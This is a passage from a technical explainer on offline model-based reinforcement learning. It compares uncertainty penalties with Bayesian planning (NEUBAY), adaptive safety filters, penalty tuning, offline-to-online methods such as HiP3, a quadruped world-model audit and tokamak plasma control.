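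With labeled examples of failure, conformal calibration can instead limit the chance of accepting a dangerous action, though this too requires exchangeability. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) also points out that a filter can distinguish only what the compressed image preserves. If compression discards the sheen on a wet cup, for example, no threshold will separate wet cups from dry ones.

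A robot can also use its real prediction errors while it works. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, the gap between the predicted and observed features roughly doubled while disagreement fell. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses such gaps to adjust a safety filter through *adaptive conformal inference*. In a simple version, the threshold rises by η(1 − δ) after each error that exceeds it and falls by ηδ after each one that does not, where η sets the size of the adjustments. At δ = 0.05, one large error raises the threshold as much as 19 small ones lower it, so the threshold settles where about one error in 20 exceeds it, even if the world changes.

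The filter treats the threshold as the range of errors to expect and plans for the worst case within it, so it becomes more cautious after unexpectedly large errors. *When World Models Lie* reports fewer failures in simulation and on real hardware, with task performance preserved. But the filter can react only after it has observed an error, so an arm with worn gripper pads may have to drop a cup before the filter becomes more cautious.

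## What caution costs in performance

A cautious agent gives up reward when it rules out a better policy because the data cover that policy too poorly. In the earlier choice between two grips, the arm chose the well-documented grip A. If the rarely tried grip B was actually better, the arm lost about 0.3 in reward per cup. This loss comes with a guarantee based on lower bounds, even if the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty is exactly right.

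A badly set penalty also reduces reward, separately from poor data coverage. When B had 30 successes in 40 tries, its lower bound was just above A's, so the arm chose B. If an engineer doubles both margins, the bounds become 0.32 for B and 0.46 for A, and the arm goes back to A even though the data haven't changed. Margins that are too small also reduce reward, because the agent then exploits errors in its estimates. A better choice of λ removes the loss from a badly set penalty, but only more data can remove the loss from poor coverage. Benchmark scores usually combine the two losses.

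### Planning for the average plausible world

Ni and colleagues make the fullest case against building pessimism into the agent. Their method, NEUBAY (from "neutral Bayesian"), subtracts nothing for uncertainty.

Ni and colleagues introduce the idea with a two-option bandit. Option 0 gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The logs contain only option 0, so the agent has no data on option 1. When the researchers trained an ensemble of reward models on these logs, the models' disagreement was about ten times as large for option 1 as for option 0. With a large enough penalty on disagreement, the agent chooses option 0 for all 100 rounds of every test, even if option 1 always gives a reward.

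A pessimistic method such as RAMBO plans for the worst model that fits the data. The Bayesian alternative is to do well on average across the plausible models:

maximize [ average of J(π, m) over models m drawn from P ]

J(π, m) is the policy's expected return in model m, and P is a probability distribution over the models. The policy can depend on everything that has happened so far in the run, not just the current state, so it can try option 1 a few times and then settle on the better option based on how often option 1 gave a reward.

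Suppose the robot arm has 100 cups to move. Grip A works half the time, so the arm would move about 50 cups on average if it always used A. An untested grip is equally likely to work 90 percent or 10 percent of the time. The arm tries the new grip on five cups and keeps using it if at least three tries succeed. Otherwise it goes back to A. If the new grip is good, the arm moves about 90 cups on average, 40 more than with A alone. If it is bad, the arm moves about 48, two fewer than with A alone.

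In the bandit experiment, the Bayesian agent did slightly worse than the cautious one when option 1 was bad and much better when option 1 was good. Ni and colleagues also prove that, for skewed datasets like the one in this experiment, the best Bayesian policy can outperform the best worst-case policy by a definite margin.

This argument depends on errors doing little harm. With the bad grip, the arm fails on four or five of its first five cups. That failure rate may be acceptable when handling cups, but not when treating patients. A bandit problem also lets the agent try again after a bad choice, whereas a robot that falls over may be unable to get up. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

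### How NEUBAY learns without a penalty

For tasks with many steps, the procedure is:

1. Train 100 world models on the logs.
2. Pick a recorded state, along with the history that led to it, and draw one of the models at random.
3. Let the policy act in that model until the episode ends or the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold.
4. Update the policy and its Q-values on a mixture of simulated and recorded steps, then return to item 2.

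Each rollout uses a single model, so a policy with memory can learn to recognize that model's dynamics and adjust to them. MOPO draws each next state from a randomly chosen network, so the policy has no consistent dynamics to recognize.

The threshold in item 3 is the largest disagreement on any recorded state-action pair. NEUBAY therefore still uses uncertainty estimates, but to decide where to stop simulating. Unlike MOReL, which sends the agent to a state with large negative rewards, NEUBAY does not penalize stopping. If all 100 models make the same wrong prediction about a grip, the rollout continues and the policy trains on that prediction.

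Without a fixed limit on length, rollouts can become very long. In 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the longest quarter of rollouts began somewhere between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task. Long rollouts help to control the overestimation that short ones can cause. After H simulated steps, the value target is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_H + γ^H · Q(last simulated step)

With γ = 0.99, the final Q-value has a weight of 95 percent after five steps but 8 percent after 256. At 256 steps, the target depends mostly on the model's predicted rewards, which Ni and colleagues found to be less biased than the Q-values.

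This works only if the model stays accurate for that long. Ni and colleagues use *layer normalization*, which rescales the numbers inside each network to a fixed overall size. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so its total drift grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Without layer normalization, predicted states on one HalfCheetah dataset began to diverge after about ten steps.

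### Where the method gains and loses

The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best conservative method. For the robot hand and the mazes, the comparison covers only methods with a world model.

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walkers and runners, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walkers and runners, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL robot hand, 6 datasets | 21.1 | 28.1 |
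| D4RL mazes with a four-legged robot, 6 datasets | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Breaking these averages down by type of dataset gives results that fit the bandit argument. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. If the data come from a competent controller that always acts in much the same way, trying something else offers less potential gain and more room for error.

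NeoRL, a benchmark from 2022, tests this situation. It uses the same three simulated robots as D4RL, but its data come from more deterministic policies, like logs from a factory controller that rarely varies its actions. On NeoRL, NEUBAY trails the best conservative method by 8.6 points, compared with 3.5 on D4RL.

Ni and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. In the table below, "no memory" means the policy sees only the current state, and "earlier stopping" means a rollout ends when disagreement exceeds the 99th percentile of its values in the data. The last two rows leave out datasets on which the scores were zero.

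| Tasks | Full method | 20 models | 5 models | No memory | Earlier stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walkers and runners | 80.1 | 71.6 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 45.1 |
| NeoRL | 64.7 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 66.8 | 36.3 |
| Robot hand | 42.2 | 30.0 | 32.6 | 36.4 | 16.0 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 33.2 | 28.8 | 1.3 | 38.4 |

A large ensemble helps even though the agent applies no penalty when the models disagree. With only five models, one model's false prediction affects a fifth of all rollouts, and the five may miss possibilities that a hundred would include.

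The results in the memory column fit the bandit argument less well. An agent without memory cannot adapt to what it finds during a run, yet it lost only 4.3 points on D4RL's walkers and runners and gained 2.1 on NeoRL. On these tasks, most of NEUBAY's success seems to come from long rollouts that keep the Q-values under control. Adaptation may matter more in the mazes, where removing memory reduced the score to almost nothing.

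### How much penalty is too much

Ni and colleagues then added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and kept everything else the same. They divided the disagreement by its average over the dataset, so λ is the amount subtracted at a step with average disagreement.

| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walkers and runners | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
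| NeoRL | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Ni and colleagues found that a weak penalty made almost no difference on D4RL's locomotion tasks, while a strong one lowered scores by more than 20 points. On the other tasks, every penalty lowered the average score. But they had tuned the other settings for an agent without a penalty (λ = 0) and did not retune them, so the comparison favors that agent.

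Some datasets also gained much more than the averages show. With the right λ, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper's medium data, from 24.5 to 48.2 on Hopper's random data, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on human demonstrations of turning a pen. Each of these datasets needed a different λ. Using the best λ on just the two Hopper datasets would raise NEUBAY's D4RL average to about 86.4, above the best conservative method's 83.6. Heavy penalties did the most harm on low-quality data, significantly lowering scores on 6 of 8 datasets, and barely affected scores on the medium-expert data.

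Zhai and colleagues trained a version of MOPO that adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward instead of subtracting a penalty, and it outscored the original on some D4RL datasets. This suggests that MOPO's penalty was ruling out useful behavior on those datasets, though the group's final method still uses a penalty.

### Choosing the penalty without trials

Researchers found the λ that suits Hopper's medium data by training policies with several values and running each one in the simulator. The offline setting is supposed to rule out such tests. An engineer who may not let an untested policy control the robot cannot compare several policies by running them.

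Most published scores depend on such trials. NEUBAY has no λ to tune, but Ni and colleagues still tuned two other settings for each dataset: the learning rate of the policy's memory and the share of real data in the training mixture. They did this by measuring how well the final policies performed in the true environment, and they reported the best results. They describe this as common practice among the methods they compare against.

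Researchers who pick the best result are also subject to the optimizer's curse. Suppose five settings are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best score will, on average, be about 5.8 points too high. A difference of a few points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the researchers evaluated the chosen setting again in fresh runs.

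Some methods choose a setting without trials, but they rely on the same limited data. *Fitted Q evaluation* learns the Q-values of one fixed policy from the logs and uses them to estimate that policy's return. If the policy often takes actions missing from the logs, this estimate can be wrong for the same reasons as any other Q-value. Ni and colleagues suggest testing candidate policies in the learned models instead, but a policy that exploits an error shared by all the models would still pass the test.

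An engineer could also choose λ on a similar task where trials are safe. But the three datasets that gained most from a penalty each needed a different value, even though two of them came from the same simulated robot.

### Relaxing the caution as new data arrive

In *offline-to-online* learning, the agent continues to practice after its offline training. It can then correct some of its mistakes, and its initial caution may become a handicap. Retraining the models on the new data can weaken a penalty on their disagreement, but a policy that has learned to avoid unfamiliar states may not collect that data.

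*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the best policy to start online training from depends on whether the task changes. In its first experiment, a policy trained to seek high predicted reward adapted best when the task changed, while one trained to stay where the model was certain did best when the task stayed the same. An engineer who has to fix λ during offline training must therefore guess whether the task will change.

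The paper's method, HiP3, postpones the choice of how to balance reward against certainty. It treats high predicted reward and high certainty as separate goals and trains a pool of policies, each with a different balance between them. The certainty score is exp(−u/1.5), where u is the model's uncertainty. HiP3 then discards any policy that another one beats on both goals.

When practice begins, HiP3 runs the policies on the new task, keeps the best few, and chooses among them at every step. For each policy k, it computes

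score = predicted reward of policy k in state s + ω · √( sᵀ · A_k⁻¹ · s )

A_k summarizes the states in which policy k has already acted, and ω sets the weight of the second term, which is large when the policy has rarely acted in similar states. This term has the same form as the penalty in pessimistic value iteration, but here it is a bonus for exploring. HiP3 then runs the policy with the highest score and updates only that policy.

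The table shows average scores after 100,000 steps of practice, starting from twelve D4RL datasets. The changed tasks differ from the originals in gravity, friction, noise and reward.

| Method | Same task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| PEX | 54.4 | 40.3 |
| AWAC | 59.6 | 44.9 |
| Cal-QL | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| MBPO, no offline training | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |

PEX, AWAC and Cal-QL start with offline training, and Cal-QL is a version of conservative Q-learning designed for practice after that training. On average, all three did worse than MBPO, which had no offline training. MBPO has the advantage of a world model during practice, so caution may not explain the whole gap.

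On the medium-expert data, where the old policies were good, HiP3 did worse than AWAC on all three robots when the task stayed the same. On Walker2d, it scored 79.3 to AWAC's 105.8. So keeping a range of policies helped most when the data were poor or the task had changed.

HiP3's average on four changed tasks fell from 82.1 to 62.6 when the researchers replaced its way of building the pool with five fixed weightings of reward against certainty. It fell only to 78.4 when they ranked the initial policies with fitted Q evaluation instead of trial runs. This smaller drop is encouraging for tuning without trials, but HiP3 could still correct a poor ranking during practice, which a purely offline agent can't do.

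HiP3 uses trial runs for ranking in addition to the 100,000 steps of practice. Its performance also drops at the start of practice, as it does with earlier methods. This only delays learning in a simulator, but on a real machine it could be the most dangerous part of the process.

### A walking robot trained in a world model

Tests on physical machines are rarer and usually lack the comparisons that benchmarks provide. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) trained a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, to walk at commanded speeds. It used a world model with five predictors and subtracted λ times their disagreement from the reward.

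They first trained policies with different values of λ and then ran them outside the learned model:

| Penalty weight | In the learned model | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| λ ≤ 0.5 | High rewards | Collisions, or failure to walk |
| λ = 1 | Steadily rising rewards | Effective walking |
| λ ≥ 2 | Little exploration | Standing still or making small movements |

The usable range was narrow, since halving the weight led to failure and doubling it left the robot almost motionless. An engineer who looked only at rewards in the learned model would have preferred the weights that failed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weight needs careful tuning and may have to change between tasks.

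The penalized agent was compared in simulation with the same algorithm without a penalty on a robot arm, a humanoid and ANYmal D. The penalty mattered most for the two walking robots, where agents without it fell or collided. Broad data reduced the problem for the arm. These results differ from NEUBAY's, but the agents also differ in rollout length, ensemble size and memory, so the penalty alone can't explain the contrast.

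For the physical test, the researchers collected about an hour of data, or 180,000 time steps, while an existing controller walked the real robot. A program chose random speeds and rejected any that would take the robot outside a safe rectangle. The team then trained a new policy on these data without a physics simulator and ran it on the robot. The evidence is a video of the robot walking. On a later project page, researchers at ETH Zurich report hardware performance comparable to that of strong agents that had learned by practicing, and better than agents trained in a simulator once they added a modest amount of real data.

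### When the penalty teaches the robot to fall

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined the world model that Li and colleagues released. Singh trained policies inside the model and many variants of it, then tested them in a separate physics simulation of the robot, not on hardware.

Two policies that Singh trained in the released model walked, but they fell in more than a third of episodes on average. The original team's policy fell in 1 of 80. Singh trained for only 500 updates, compared with 2,500 in Li and colleagues' settings, so these results don't show how good the method can be.

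Singh then trained world models from scratch on the team's ten released episodes, whose 10,000 steps included no falls. Three of these models had a single predictor and hence no penalty for disagreement. Policies trained in them earned higher rewards in simulation than a policy trained in the released model, but fell in every test. Adding four more predictors and a penalty did not solve the problem. One policy stood still, and another fell every time.

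Singh trained a model with five predictors on a larger dataset of 6 million steps, which included falls and random movements. During policy training, the average simulated episode shrank from 228 steps to one. The predictors disagreed so much that the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each episode immediately. This can happen when every step is penalized and the task stops at the first failure. The same penalty had worked in the released model, whose predictors disagreed less.

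This failure clearly illustrates a badly set penalty rather than an unavoidable loss of performance from caution. Singh also found two mistakes in how the new models had been trained, one in how the states were scaled and the other in using too few training steps. Either could have contributed to the failure.

Better predictions did not reliably lead to better walking. Singh made 18 copies of the released model and trained them briefly on data from the test simulation. All 18 became more accurate over one and eight steps, but most of the policies trained in 13 of them failed. Running the original team's policy inside each copy was a better way to predict which copies would produce policies that walked. Those copies tended to be the ones in which the original policy followed commands well, or in which the predictors disagreed little about its movements. This check can be done without trials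 on a robot, but only with a policy that already works.

### Controlling a fusion plasma

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, trained a controller for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The controller had to adjust particle beams, microwave heating and gas flow to control how fast the plasma rotates at each distance from its center.

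They trained 25 world models on about 18,000 past experiments, each lasting about four seconds. They then used PPO to train a policy inside these models, drawing a new model for each simulated run. Like NEUBAY, the method is designed to do well across plausible models and has no uncertainty penalty. The table compares its tracking error with that of several other methods (lower is better).

| Method | Tracking error |
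|---|---|
| PPO in the learned models, no penalty | 29.5 |
| EDAC | 32.1 |
| MOBILE | 33.0 |
| Imitation | 36.5 |
| RAMBO | 40.1 |
| COMBO | 51.5 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 54.5 |
| TD3+BC | 58.7 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 80.8 |
| MOPO | 84.6 |

Only 3 of the 12 alternatives to imitation outperformed it, including three methods not listed here among the 12. Sonker and colleagues conclude that conservative penalties made the agents too cautious for such a small dataset and complex task. But EDAC and MOBILE are also pessimistic and came close to PPO, so the size and form of the penalty may matter more than whether there is one.

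The comparison also took place inside the learned models, because time on the tokamak is scarce. PPO had trained in those same models, although the test averaged their predictions instead of drawing one model per run. If all 25 models shared an error, PPO could learn to exploit it and still score well. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tied testing even more closely to training, because the single learned plasma model that generated its 725,270 training steps also served as the true environment in its tests.

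Sonker and colleagues then ran the PPO policy on the real tokamak for one experiment. The controller adjusted the beams and gas when the target changed, and the rotation followed the target, but with a persistent offset. An unexplained jump also appeared near the plasma's core. The researchers did not run another controller for comparison, so the experiment shows that the policy could operate the machine but not that leaving out the penalty helped.

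Part of the trouble was that the models had learned from smooth measurements reconstructed after each experiment, while the controller received noisier estimates in real time. In a follow-up, *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026), Sonker, Hu and colleagues trained a network to convert the smooth measurements into realistic noisy ones and showed those to the policy during training. They also gave the policy a summary of the recent past, taken from the world models' memory, so it could adapt to different plasma conditions. They again used no penalty.

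In simulated tests with realistic measurements, the converter improved the return for rotation control from −1,032 to −405. To check whether the policy was exploiting its training models, the researchers repeated the test in a separately trained model of a different design, where the return improved from −1,544 to −482. An uncertainty penalty in the world model wouldn't have addressed this problem, because the error was in what the controller observed.

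The researchers ran the new policy in two real experiments. The typical error was about 20 percent of the average target for rotation and 52 percent for electron temperature, which stayed too high for much of the run. Neither experiment included another controller for comparison, and the researchers present both as demonstrations, not as statistical evidence of improvement.
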